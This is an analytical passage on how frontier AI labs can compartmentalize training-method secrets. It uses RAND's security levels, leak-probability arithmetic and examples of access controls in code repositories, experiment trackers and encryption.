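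Narrower compartments lead to more requests to share information between them. With *n* compartments, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might need to exchange information, so 6 compartments make 15 pairs and 30 make 435. Most pairs will never need to, but someone has to judge each request that does come up, and a busy compartment owner will soon start approving requests by habit.

Exceptions also accumulate. Suppose a compartment is drawn too narrowly, with 15 people, and its owner adds two more each month to solve urgent problems but never removes anyone. After two years it has 63 members, which is too many, and the company has a large file of approvals.

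A lab can use its own records to check whether its compartments are too narrow or too broad. If two compartments have nearly the same members, separating them adds paperwork and protects very little, so the lab might as well merge them. If half of a compartment's members have never opened half of its material, the lab should probably split it. Frequent requests across the same boundary suggest that it separates material someone needs for a single job.

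### Owners, lists and codenames

Each compartment needs an owner who decides what may leave it and who may enter. In RAND's example, the owner of the training compartment authorizes transfers to other teams. The owner has to understand the work, since a security officer who doesn't know the technique can't tell whether a request is reasonable. But a research manager has deadlines and will be tempted to say yes to anyone who can help meet them, so it would be sensible for someone outside the team to review the owner's decisions now and then.

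The owner's main tool is the authorization list. At ISL3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want it to show what access each named person has, with a documented approval for every addition, removal and temporary exception. The company also has to check the list regularly against what its computer systems and door locks actually permit. (Their overview of ISL2 already mentions authorization lists, but the detailed measures for that level call only for informal sharing rules.) A separate document records the compartment's purpose, the kinds of insight it may hold, and the systems and repositories that belong to it.

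Codenames let people manage a secret project without describing it. The name appears in access settings, support tickets and nondisclosure agreements, so many people outside the compartment will see it. OpenAI's "Strawberry" was a good choice because the word has no obvious connection with a model that reasons before answering. If OpenAI had called a recurrent-depth project "Loop", anyone who saw a calendar invitation would have had a hint about the method. Only authorized people should see the record of which codename refers to which work.

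RAND's example codenames, ALPINE for the training team and SUMMIT for the data team, both suggest mountains. This is a small flaw if an outsider might guess that related names mean related work. A larger limitation is that codenames hide a project much less well from colleagues than from someone reading stolen tickets, because colleagues usually know who is on the training team and can work out what ALPINE covers from who goes to its meetings.

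Before admitting someone to a compartment, its owner should establish what information they need and whether a summary would be enough. The new member then signs a nondisclosure agreement that cites the codename, sets out the handling rules and forbids sharing the contents with other compartments. Training, with periodic refreshers, covers what may cross the compartment's boundary and how to report a suspected violation. The company should give the new member access to the files only after they have signed the agreement and completed the initial training.

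Reading someone out is harder, because the company can withdraw their access but can't make them forget what they know. For employees who leave, RAND's measures start at ISL2: the company promptly cancels their access, recovers its devices, gets confirmation that they have returned or deleted any data in personal accounts, and reminds them of their continuing obligations. The company should do much the same when employees change teams, or they will accumulate access with each move. The owner should also keep a record of former members, because they still know the secret but aren't on the current list.

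### Dr. Chen's request at each level

RAND's levels of compartmentalization begin at ISL2. The table shows what happens at each level when Dr. Chen asks about the training recipe and the data mix. The last column covers the case where an attacker has taken over her account.

| Level | What she receives | Who approves it | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | The full recipe, pasted into a chat channel | Nobody | The full recipe |
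| ISL1 | The full recipe, in the training team's repository | Nobody | The full recipe and other teams' insights |
| ISL2 | A summary of how efficiency varies with the data mix | The head of the training team, at her manager's request | The data team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | A sanitized summary by a researcher cleared for ALPINE | ALPINE's owner | SUMMIT material open to her and the summary |
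| ISL4 | A similar summary, with a hidden marker unique to her copy | Two authorized people in ALPINE | The same as at ISL3, but a leaked copy can be traced |
| ISL5 | A similar summary, carried over on physical media | ALPINE staff under a two-person rule, with a security officer's review | The same, and only from inside SUMMIT's isolated site |

The biggest improvement comes between ISL1 and ISL2. At ISL1 the company has good ordinary security, with encrypted messages, central storage and two-step logins, but any employee's login opens every team's repository. An attacker can therefore try every employee until one falls for a fake email. At ISL2, the training team closes its repository to people outside the team, and anyone who wants wider access has to justify it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say ISL2 relies on managers' judgment and the company's culture. Nothing stops the head of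 the training team from sending out the whole recipe when in a hurry.

At ISL3, the company formalizes the custom. It documents its compartments, assigns codewords, has members sign the specific nondisclosure agreements, and connects the authorization lists to its login systems, which block anyone not listed. Dr. Chen never opens an ALPINE document. She receives the summary, tagged with its origin and classification, through a logged channel, and monitoring software raises an alert because nothing has passed from ALPINE to SUMMIT before.

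An alert about the first transfer from one compartment to another would mean little by itself, because six compartments have 30 possible directions of transfer and each will have a first time. The logs are more useful for spotting one person who requests material from many compartments, which an employee working for a foreign intelligence service might have to do.

At ISL4, each compartment has its own encryption keys and, where feasible, its own system for managing them. Sensitive compartments no longer share databases or file systems, and independent assessors try to breach each boundary. Two people in ALPINE must approve Dr. Chen's request. A hardened transfer system then re-encrypts the summary from ALPINE's keys to SUMMIT's, and software on her computer marks any document she writes from the summary so that the same export limits apply to it.

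An attacker who controls every server in SUMMIT still can't decrypt ALPINE's files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the attacker learns "nothing about ALPINE", which is slightly too strong, because SUMMIT has the summary. Separate keys also limit a planted employee to one area of research, unless the employee is an integrator, because someone who legitimately holds the keys to four compartments can decrypt all four.

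ISL5 is meant to remove that exception. People in the most sensitive compartments work in only one. Transferring to another requires a formal review and, where appropriate, a cooling-off period, during which some of their knowledge will go out of date. The teams occupy separate shielded sites and use different suppliers, so that one compromised vendor doesn't expose them all.

Dr. Chen no longer knows who works in ALPINE. She sends her question to administrators who may know that a request exists but are not cleared for its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it on a removable drive to a handoff point and wipe the drive afterwards. A spy service would have to recruit someone in each compartment or break into each site to get both teams' secrets.

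It is unclear how a lab would train a frontier model this way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on working in several compartments is especially hard for AI research, because researchers often have to combine ideas from different areas. Software can do some of the combining, and one of their ISL3 measures has build systems assemble the secret components only while a job runs. But when a training run fails, the person diagnosing it may need to see both the data and the recipe. A lab could put both in one compartment, but each person in it would then have access to more secrets.

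The ladder is based on expert judgment. RAND consulted 20 specialists around a workshop in May 2025, and its breakdown of their expertise lists only one in AI research, compared with four each in security engineering and security leadership. They strongly agreed that protecting insights requires sophisticated compartmentalization, and mostly agreed about the two lowest levels. They were much more divided over whether the benefits of the higher levels outweigh the drawbacks. The group was better placed to judge how a thief would get in than whether researchers could work within these boundaries.

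Dr. Chen receives much the same information at ISL2 and above. The additional measures make the exchange harder for an attacker to bypass, but the exchange still depends on the summary.

### When the summary gives away the secret

A sanitized summary includes the result a colleague needs but leaves out the secret method that produces it. The writer should start from the decision the colleague must make. Dr. Chen is choosing which data to prioritize, so she may need only a ranking of five sources by how much they improve training. A curve showing the recipe's efficiency at every possible data mix would be more convenient for her, but it would also reveal more about how the recipe works.

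Sharing only a summary with another team works best when the secret is big and complicated. If the recipe takes tens of thousands of lines of code, a one-page summary for the data team leaves out nearly all of it. But suppose the whole trick is to train on short documents first and long ones later. The data team has to sort the documents by length, so asking them to do it reveals the trick, even if the request omits the reasons, the code and the project's name.

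Recurrent depth would have posed the same difficulty. The engineers who run a looped model need to know what determines its cost, including how many times the input goes through the same layers, and that detail reveals the idea. Nothing indicates that The Information learned about Astra from a summary of this kind, but its report shows how much one sentence can convey. According to Kahn, several safety experts worried that other companies would follow OpenAI and take the technique further, which they could do knowing only that OpenAI had used it.

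Summaries that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. The data team learns which documents help, the inference team learns how much memory the model uses, and the hardware team learns how often its chips exchange results. Someone who sees all three summaries may be able to reconstruct the design. The ISL3 monitoring that flags repeated copying from several compartments to one place could catch this if the summaries are sent through the logged channel, but not if someone hears them in three meetings, because those conversations aren't logged.

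The person who checks a summary has to know the secret it might reveal to recognize it. At ISL5, the security officer who reviews ALPINE's answer must therefore be cleared for ALPINE and understand the research. Otherwise the officer can remove codenames and code but will miss the sentence about document length.

If no safe summary exists, ALPINE's staff can do the analysis themselves and send Dr. Chen only the decision, such as "collect more from the second source". She then loses the chance to notice if they have misunderstood her data. The alternative is to read her into ALPINE, which adds one more person who knows the recipe and, at ISL5, would mean taking her out of SUMMIT.

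## Counting who knows, and the odds that a secret holds

Every person a lab admits to a compartment makes a leak a little more likely. The size of the increase depends on how many people already know the secret and how often such people leak. There is little public evidence about how many people know, and almost none about how often they leak. Simple arithmetic can still show which of a lab's choices most affect the risk.

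### How many people know a training recipe

Headcount sets an upper limit on how many current staff can know a secret. The Information reported in late 2023 that Anthropic had grown that year from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770. By February 2026 Anthropic had about 2,000 (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees*). Palazzolo's chart of the company's leaders, *Anthropic* (2026), gives around 3,000 for May, and Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* (2026) gives 4,747 for June. Revelio, which sells workforce data, probably counts differently, since Anthropic is unlikely to have hired 1,700 people in a month and Revelio's figure for 2023 is also about twice The Information's.

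The evidence for OpenAI is worse. The ontargetish web article *Anthropic hits $30B revenue with 5,000 staff*, which is hardly authoritative, puts OpenAI at 4,500 employees in 2026, with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles such figures, warns that companies and the press report them sporadically and that a number published today may be months old. Good counts for 2025 are missing, though Anthropic must have passed 1,000 employees between December 2023 and February 2026.

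Many of these people sell the product, keep the accounts or write contracts, and have no reason to know how the lab trains its models. The contributor lists in technical reports don't reliably show how many people do know, because they record who deserves credit. A list can name someone who built one benchmark and omit an administrator who can open every repository.

Sorting people by what they could reveal is more useful. No lab has published counts for these groups, so the ranges below are guesses for a company of 3,000 to 5,000 people.

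| What the person can do | Rough number |
|---|---|
| Explain at least one restricted technique | 200 to 1,000 |
| Look up techniques that they don't use in their own work | 100 to 2,000 |
| Explain most of the recipe, because they combine its parts (integrators) | 10 to 100 |

The range for integrators is based on Amodei's remark to Patel that very few people could leak every compute multiplier, and on Aschenbrenner's guess that dozens of people know about a single breakthrough. If Aschenbrenner was right, the number who know about all of them should be smaller. The range for people who can look things up is the widest because it depends on permissions. At a lab that keeps most of its code in one open repository, nearly every engineer belongs to this group.

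One insider estimate suggests that ordinary technical staff know a good deal despite compartments. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between a well-connected outside researcher and the company's chief executive. However, they meant information that helps with AI safety, and they considered architecture and algorithms the least important part of it, so an employee could close most of that gap without knowing the training recipe.

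### From Amodei's guarantee to a leak rate

Amodei offered no data for his guarantee that a 1,000-person company where everyone knows every secret has a leaker and a spy, but it implies a minimum rate of leakers. If each employee has a chance *q* of being a leaker, the chance that a company of 1,000 has none is (1 − *q*)^1000. For that to be as low as 1 percent, *q* has to be just under 0.5 percent, or about one employee in 220. At that rate, a company of 150 would have even odds of employing a leaker. His claim about leakers can therefore hold even if more than 99 percent of employees would never leak, because the chance of having at least one leaker rises as a company hires.

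The same reasoning works over time. Suppose *N* people know a secret and each has a chance *p* of leaking it in any given year. A leak here means that the secret reaches a rival or a foreign government, whether the person sells it, lets it slip at a party or gives it away in a job interview. The chance that nobody leaks for *t* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *Nt* times. When *p* is small this is very close to e^(−*Npt*), so

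chance of a leak within *t* years ≈ 1 − e^(−*Npt*).

*Np* is the expected number of leaks per year. If *p* is 0.5 percent, or one leak a year for every 200 people who know the secret, the chance of a leak within a year is 99 percent with 1,000 holders and 14 percent with 30. The 0.5 percent is an assumption, chosen because it is close to the rate at which Amodei would be right. The table shows the same calculation for rates ten times lower and ten times higher.

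| People who know | *p* = 0.05% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39% | 99% | over 99% |
| 300 | 14% | 78% | over 99% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |

Shortening the list helps at every leak rate, but how much it helps varies a lot. If each person has a 5 percent chance of leaking in a year, a lab that cuts its list from 1,000 people to 30 will still probably lose the secret within the year. Smaller risks also accumulate, so a 14 percent chance of a leak each year becomes 36 percent over three years.

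### Twenty compartments and the people who know them all

Suppose a lab splits its recipe into 20 compartments, each with 30 members who belong to no other. Each compartment has a 14 percent chance of leaking within a year. But 600 people now hold part of the recipe, and the chance that at least one compartment leaks is 95 percent. On average, nearly three compartments will leak each year.

Compartments limit a typical leak to a twentieth of the recipe. Some leaks still happen, so whether anything has ever leaked is a poor measure of whether compartments work.

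That benefit depends on the integrators. If 25 more people know the contents of all 20 compartments, there is a 12 percent chance that one of them leaks everything within a year. They also make each compartment less safe. If a compartment has 30 names on its list, 55 people know what is in it, so its yearly risk of a leak is 24 percent instead of 14.

Some integrators are obvious, such as the research leads who decide which techniques go into the next big training run and the engineers who work out why it crashed. Others are less obvious. An executive who sits through every project review may learn the idea behind most of the compartments, and an administrator with full permissions can look up all of them. An internal AI tool that doesn't check permissions could give hundreds of engineers the same access.

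Cutting the integrators from 25 to 10 would lower the chance of losing the entire recipe to 5 percent. A lab could also arrange them in tiers, for example by sorting the 20 compartments into four groups of five, giving each group 10 people who know only that group, and letting five people know everything. The chance of losing the entire recipe would then drop to 2.5 percent, but the chance of losing at least a quarter of it would be 20 percent, because 45 people could leak that much. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to lose the whole recipe than a quarter of it. To a thief, a quarter may be worth about a quarter as much as the whole if the recipe is a set of separate tricks, but very little if the parts only work together.

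These estimates assume that integrators leak at the same rate as everyone else, which is optimistic. They know the most, so a foreign intelligence service would target them first and a rival would offer them the most money. If their rate is 2 percent instead of 0.5, the chance that one of the 25 leaks everything is 39 percent. Concentrating knowledge in fewer people is still worthwhile, because 25 integrators would be as risky as 1,000 ordinary employees only if each integrator were 40 times as likely to leak.

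### People who leave, and lists that grow

Former members of a compartment still count in the formula, because the chance of a leak depends on the total time that people spend knowing the secret, measured in person-years. Thirty people over three years make 90 person-years, which gives the 36 percent above. If six of the 30 leave each year and the lab replaces them, there are 18 former members after three years, and the total is about 117 person-years. If former members leak at the same rate as current ones, the chance of a leak is then 44 percent.

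Former employees may well leak more. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an amateur attacker could feasibly exploit them. A researcher who joins a rival can also leak a secret without handing over a document or intending any harm, just by steering her new team away from an experiment that she knows will fail. But much of what she knows may be obsolete after a year or two.

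Growth has a similar effect. The compartment that starts with 15 members and adds two a month accumulates 78 person-years over two years instead of 30, which raises the chance of a leak from 14 percent to 32 percent. The owner approved 48 reasonable requests to join without anyone ever deciding to take that risk.

### When a rival finds it independently

A secret can also lose its value without leaking, if another lab has the same idea. Suppose rivals together would rediscover an insight at a rate of *m* times a year. If there are four rivals and each would need a year on average, *m* = 4. The secret stays exclusive until the first leak or rediscovery, so the two rates add up, and the secret stays exclusive for 1/(*Np* + *m*) years on average.

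| Expected leaks per year (*Np*) | Months of exclusivity if *m* = 1 | Months of exclusivity if *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (1,000 holders) | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.15 (30 holders) | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| 0 (perfect secrecy) | 12.0 | 3.0 |

If rivals would take a year to find an insight on their own, restricting it to 30 people keeps it from them for more than eight extra months. If they would find it in three months, the same restrictions add less than seven weeks. The bottom row also shows that once the list is down to 30, further effort adds little. Even perfect secrecy would add less than two months in the first case and about three days in the second.

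The right value of *m* differs from one insight to the next, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. According to Buck and Anders, people at Anthropic and OpenAI already knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data, before DeepMind published them. Keeping those laws secret would have gained DeepMind little against its closest competitors. By contrast, Buck and Anders say that OpenAI kept its o1 model secret for about ten months, and they have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew the method behind it. If so, a lab can't easily tell how exclusive its secrets are, and therefore which ones are worth guarding.

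They also guess that working inside a lab is now worth about as much as seeing the outside world's information, including rumors, 2.5 months early. This guess covers everything that would be useful for safety work, including how companies train a model's character and how trustworthy their managers are, so it is weak evidence of how long training methods in particular stay secret. If 2.5 months were the average life of a secret, *Np* + *m* would be nearly 5 a year.

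Leaks and rediscovery aren't really separate, either. If a rival hears that a certain approach works, even without learning the method, it will put its best people on it, which raises *m*. A lab that compartmentalizes the details while half the company talks about the general idea may keep its secret for much less time than the formula suggests.

### Grimes's model of conspiracies

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* from real cases was about conspiracies. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to show that a hoax as big as a faked moon landing could not have stayed hidden. He assumed that conspirators generally try to keep quiet, that one leak from any of them is enough to expose the conspiracy, and that no outsider discovers it. His formula for the chance of exposure within *t* years is

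1 − e^(−*t*φ), where φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Here φ is the chance that at least one of *N* conspirators leaks in a given year. Grimes estimated the leak rate, *p*, from three real secrets that insiders had exposed. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out, then solved for *p*.

| Case | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
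|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
| The Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

He then used the lowest rate, the one most favorable to the conspirators. Even so, he found that at most about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with less than a 5 percent risk of exposure. He also found that a moon-landing hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would very probably have been exposed within four years.

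These rates are far below the 0.5 percent assumed for AI labs. If 1,000 people all knew a training recipe, the chance of a leak within a year would be 0.4 percent at Grimes's lowest rate, which would make need-to-know nearly pointless, and 22 percent at his highest.

Within days, a commenter on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that Grimes had used a formula for a constant leak rate in cases where conspirators die and the rate falls. As a result, some of his curves showed the chance that a conspiracy had already been exposed falling over time. That is impossible because, as Robbins (2017) explains in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, nobody can make an exposed conspiracy secret again. Grimes accepted the point, and in his *Correction* (2016) he replaced *t*φ with the sum of φ over the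 whole period. His main results didn't change because they assumed a constant number of conspirators. A lab would need the corrected form, since its lists grow. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied it to a growing group, though still with the lowest leak rate from 2016.

Even when the group stays the same size, his formula also limits the chance of exposure in the first year to 63 percent, however many people know, because φ is a probability and can't exceed 1. With 1,000 holders and a *p* of 0.5 percent, Grimes's formula gives 63 percent where the simpler one gives 99. For a list of 30, the two results are close, at 13 and 14 percent, so a lab with short lists could use either formula.

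The bigger problem is the data. Robbins objects that Grimes counted the National Security Agency's entire workforce, when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew about PRISM. Grimes did this deliberately, because a larger group makes each member look more discreet and he wanted a lower limit for *p*, but it makes his numbers nearly useless as estimates of how often people leak. If 30 people had known about PRISM, the same calculation would give 0.41 percent a year, a thousand times his figure. He also notes that 28 FBI agents were involved in the discredited hair analysis, and using 28 instead of 500 gives 0.44 percent. Both results are close to the 0.5 percent assumed above, but that is mostly luck, because changing who counts as knowing can produce almost any rate from these cases.

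In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) adds two objections that apply to AI labs. One is that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, since nobody can list the ones that didn't, and this makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. With training methods, the bias could easily go the other way. A surveillance scandal makes headlines when someone exposes it, but a rival that obtains a training method has good reason to use it quietly, so the original lab may still believe its secret is safe.

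Hagen's other objection is that one leak often isn't enough to expose a conspiracy. Several insiders raised the alarm about the National Security Agency's surveillance before Edward Snowden, but they had little effect because they lacked his documentary proof. A rival lab is much easier to convince than the public, because it can test a leaked method on a small model without proof that a competitor uses it. A single leak is therefore more dangerous for a lab than for a conspiracy, except when the technique helps only in very large runs, where a test would be expensive.

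### Whether people leak independently and equally often

The simple model assumes that each holder leaks independently and with the same odds, but real leaks can have common causes. The integrators' discretion hardly matters if an intruder breaks into the server where they keep their notes. If such a break-in happens once in ten years on average, the chance of losing everything within a year rises from 12 to 20 percent with 25 integrators, and it would be nearly 10 percent even with none. Beyond some point, a lab gains more by protecting the server than by removing names from the list.

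People can also leak in clusters, as when five friends leave together to join a rival. Clustering makes a leak-free year more likely. If the 30 members of a compartment leaked only in groups of five, with the same average number of leakers, the yearly chance of any leak would fall from 14 percent to 3 percent. But each leak would be worse, because five people can correct each other's mistakes and fill in what the others have forgotten.

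When everybody knows everything, the chance of a leak depends on the sum of the individual leak rates, so using the average rate for everyone works just as well. Differences between employees matter more once the lab limits who has access. Suppose ten of the 1,000 employees account for half of the total risk. Each of them leaks at a rate of 25 percent a year, and each of the other 990 at about 0.25 percent. If the lab picks 30 names at random, there is roughly a three in four chance that it avoids all ten, and the compartment's yearly risk is then 7 percent. If exactly one of the ten is picked, the risk is 28 percent. Two compartments of the same size can therefore differ fourfold in risk, and the lab may not know which level of risk it faces.

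A person's leak rate also depends on what they stand to lose and gain by leaking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", according to which a conspiracy is more likely to break when defectors have little to lose and much to gain. AI researchers are unusual because they can be rewarded without seeming to defect, by taking a better-paid job at a rival and doing it well. The rewards grow with the value of the secret, so the insights a lab most wants to keep may have the highest *p*.

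The length of the list probably affects *p* as well. When only 30 people know something, a leaker is easier to trace and has more reason to keep quiet. But a very short list also shows a foreign service whom to approach. The model includes neither effect, and nobody knows which is larger.

### Why nobody has measured the leak rate

Measuring *p* would require dividing the number of leaks by the person-years of knowing. Labs keep their access lists private, and the lists omit people who heard about a technique in conversation. Leaks are even harder to count, because a successful theft may leave no trace and people disagree about what counts as a leak. Buck says that researchers at AI companies occasionally volunteer what seems to him to be important proprietary information. This suggests that the rate isn't negligible, but he doesn't say how many people he talks to or how often this happens.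 It's also unclear whether any of those remarks helped a competitor.

Even a lab with perfect records would have trouble estimating *p*, because its lists are short. Suppose that 30 people have known a secret for two years and the lab is certain that none of them has leaked it. By a standard statistical rule, when something hasn't happened in *K* trials, the highest plausible rate is about 3/*K*. With 60 person-years and no leak, the lab could conclude only that *p* is probably below 5 percent a year. At 5 percent, there would be a 78 percent chance that at least one of those 30 people leaks the secret within the next year. To show that *p* is below 0.5 percent, the lab would need about 600 person-years without a leak, which its 25 integrators would take 24 years to accumulate.

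## Restricting access to code, data pipelines and experiment records

A lab has little control over how discreet its employees are, but it decides what their accounts can open. Restricting access to one folder is seldom enough to hide a training method, because training a model leaves descriptions of the method in half a dozen systems.

### Where the recipe is written down

The code repository contains the training program and its history, including every earlier version and the engineers' notes on why they changed it. If a team moves a secret technique to a separate repository, the old version stays in the original's history until someone deliberately removes it. It also stays on the laptop of anyone who made a full copy.

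Engineers train a model by submitting a job to a cluster, a large group of chips that many users share. The job's settings specify which program to run, how many chips it needs and how to split the model among them, and they often include the hyperparameters. A colleague who can see only the job queue can still estimate the computing power each run used by multiplying chips by hours. If a hundred similar small jobs appear overnight, she can also guess that a team is testing something.

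Data pipelines are the programs that collect, filter and mix text before training. The filters show what the lab considers good text, and the mixing file gives each source's share of the training data. A list of thirty sources and their percentages would fit on an index card but may have taken months of experiments to produce.

Checkpoints are copies of the weights that the lab saves during training so that it can resume a run after a crash. They normally include the name and dimensions of each block of weights, so an engineer can work out how many layers the network has and how wide they are. A looped design like Astra's would stand out in such a file because it would have unusually few layers for the amount of computing the model does.

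Researchers do quick analyses in notebooks, which combine code, results and notes, and they paste in whatever they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list notebooks, old checkpoints, experimental branches and abandoned repositories among the less secure copies that let a thief avoid the main access controls.

### What a chart gives away

An experiment tracker records the settings, code version and results of each training run and draws charts to compare runs. It is designed to show clearly what worked, so it may be the easiest place in the company to find confidential information.

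Suppose again that the secret is to train on short documents first and long ones later. The lab has closed the code repository but left the tracker open. A colleague finds two runs whose settings are identical except for one line, which reads "document order: random" in the first and "document order: short first" in the second. The first run takes 100,000 steps to reach a given loss, and the second takes 60,000. If each step uses the same amount of computing, she now knows from the tracker alone both the method and that it saves 40 percent of the computing.

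Renaming a setting "option 7" would hide the method but not the saving, so someone reading the experiment tracker would still know which option to ask about. The training curve might also bend where the data switches to longer documents. The tracker keeps failed runs, so someone who scrolls through a few hundred of them can learn which ideas aren't worth trying.

Dashboards summarize this material for people who don't want to read individual runs. A typical one might show the latest benchmark scores and the progress of the main training run. A dashboard reveals less than the tracker, but executives and other teams look at it, and the name of the winning experiment alone can show which approach worked.

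### What a tracker can restrict

Weights & Biases makes one of the most widely used experiment trackers. Its *Manage access control for projects* describes four visibility settings for a project, which is a collection of runs. Anyone who knows about an open project can view it and add runs. Outsiders can view a public project but not add to it, and only the team can see a team project. Only invited team members can access a restricted project, so it is close to a compartment with its own access list. Users can move runs into a restricted project but not out of it, which prevents one kind of careless leak.

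This setting was a later addition. Before it, W&B explains, a person's role on a team applied to all of the team's projects.

A restricted project still has several gaps. Team administrators can join it. If its owner or an administrator changes the setting from "restricted" to "team", every member of the team gets access at once. W&B's *Access management* describes an option that automatically adds new users to a team when they join the organization. With that option on, every new hire would also get access to the project after that change. By default, a person's role in a project follows their role on the team, so a promotion on the team can give them more permissions in a restricted project without anyone on the project deciding to grant them.

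W&B's access settings and roles apply to whole projects. A lab that wants colleagues to see a loss curve but not the training settings would probably have to record the curve in a second project.

Many roles in shared data-science software limit what people can change more than what they can see. According to Cloudera's *Access Control for Teams and Projects*, even the lowest role on the company's workbench, Viewer, lets people read a project's code, data and results. Limits on editing protect a project from vandalism or mistakes, but not from theft, which requires only read access.

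### Deciding who gets in

Role-based access control attaches permissions to job roles and assigns people to those roles. A product engineer, for example, can't open the training repository because the product role doesn't include it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect role-based access control from ISL2 upward. However, roles tend to accumulate permissions. When one data engineer needs an extra folder, the easiest solution is to add it to the role, which gives all 60 data engineers access.

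People also inherit permissions that nobody chose for them individually. GitHub's *Managing access to your projects* explains that a company can set a base permission on a planning board that applies to everyone in the organization. These boards track tasks and don't contain code, but a secret project's task list would still reveal a lot about it. A manager who picks five people for a board may not notice that the base permission already gives access to everyone else in the organization.

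Attribute-based access control, which RAND adds at ISL3, checks several facts at once. A rule might admit only a training engineer who is on the ALPINE list, uses a company laptop and connects from the office. A stolen password alone is then of little use. Anthropic uses one such check. It says in its February 2026 risk report that its systems reject operations on sensitive resources from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. These rules depend on accurate records. If the staff directory still lists someone on the team she left in March, she will keep her access.

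Just-in-time access limits how long a permission lasts. If someone needs administrator powers for two hours a week but holds them permanently, a thief who takes over the account can use them during all 168 hours of the week. Granting them only when needed removes almost 99 percent of that exposure. At ISL3, each grant must have a stated reason, such as a support ticket, and the system logs it and withdraws it automatically. Two hours is still plenty of time to copy a repository, so this control works much better against someone who steals a dormant account than against the person who asked for access.

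Two-person approval is meant for that second case, but companies use the phrase for two different rules. Under the weaker rule, a colleague approves a request for access, and the person then works alone. Under the stronger rule, which RAND recommends at ISL4 for the most sensitive insights, nobody can open the material alone. The weaker rule stops a lone thief only if the approver can recognize a bad request, and a researcher with a plausible project can usually give a good reason for needing access.

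### Separating the systems

Separate repositories prevent casual browsing and keep secret techniques out of searches of the common code. But the software that builds the training program has to read all of them, usually through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. Engineers often share the key to such an account so that they can fix problems, and the access log then shows the account's name but not which engineer used it.

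Passwords and keys also end up in the code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions on GitHub contain an unprotected password or key. At that rate, a lab whose engineers make 1,000 submissions a week in total would expose five or six passwords or keys a week to everyone who can read the repository, though a lab should have a lower rate than GitHub as a whole.

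Network segmentation divides the company's machines into zones and limits the connections between them, so that an intruder on a product server can't move directly to the training cluster. It doesn't distinguish between two employees in the same zone, and an intruder may be able to cross between zones through any service that the zones share. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a machine's location on the network is never enough protection and that companies should check the user and device as well.

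File labels are meant to solve the problem of forgotten copies. At ISL3, a label records a file's compartment and sensitivity, and the operating system can block users from saving the file to an unapproved folder or syncing it to an outside cloud service. At ISL4, the label also spreads to anything a program makes from the file, a technique called tainting. But if someone retypes the idea in a new document, that document won't carry the label. Tainting can also restrict too much. A training run that reads from 12 compartments would produce a model with 12 labels, which almost nobody would be allowed to open, so the lab would soon start granting exemptions.

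Separate encryption keys prevent the people who run the storage system from reading a compartment's files, though they can still copy them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend splitting each of the most sensitive keys into shares and requiring a minimum number of shares to use the key. But chips ordinarily have to work on decrypted data, so an administrator of the machine may be able to read the data while a job runs. Some of RAND's measures reduce the data left behind afterwards, for example by disabling hibernation, which writes the contents of memory to disk.

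All of these controls also fail if someone misconfigures them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, gives two examples from Anthropic in March of that year. A misconfigured content system revealed information about an unreleased model, and later that month the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also suggests that labs extend their inventories of internal models to training data and proprietary algorithms. Labs would then at least know which settings to check.

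### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

The fullest description of a lab's research systems is still OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). OpenAI wrote that protecting unreleased weights mattered most, but it also named "algorithmic secrets" as an asset. It ran its research on Microsoft's Azure cloud and managed jobs with Kubernetes, a common system for running software on clusters. Kubernetes permissions were role-based, and jobs could connect only to approved internet addresses.

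OpenAI researchers requested access through an internal service called AccessManager. A policy for each resource determined who could approve requests and how strict the process was. Access to storage containing model weights required more than one approver, and grants for sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed them. When an employee searched for a resource, OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest specific roles that would grant access, so that people would rely less on broad ones. Humans checked the suggestions. OpenAI also allowed exceptions for research that needed them, with other controls to compensate.

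At OpenAI, more than one person had to approve a change before engineers merged it into the infrastructure code. This rule guards against sabotage and mistakes but doesn't limit who can read the code. OpenAI did not say who could read its research code, so its description is consistent with later anonymous accounts of a common repository open to most engineers.

OpenAI had already described a deny-by-default rule for internet connections in its research environment in June 2024, although press accounts of its 2025 crackdown presented the rule as new. The company may have extended the rule to other systems later.

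OpenAI's more recent documents contain less detail about methods. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) mentioned strict access controls for "high value algorithmic secrets" but did not describe them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model weights, training data and customer data as critical assets and promises multi-party approval and detailed logging for unreleased weights. It does not list research code or experiment records separately. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with Californian and European rules on dangerous models, so the omission probably reflects what regulators ask about more than what the company protects.

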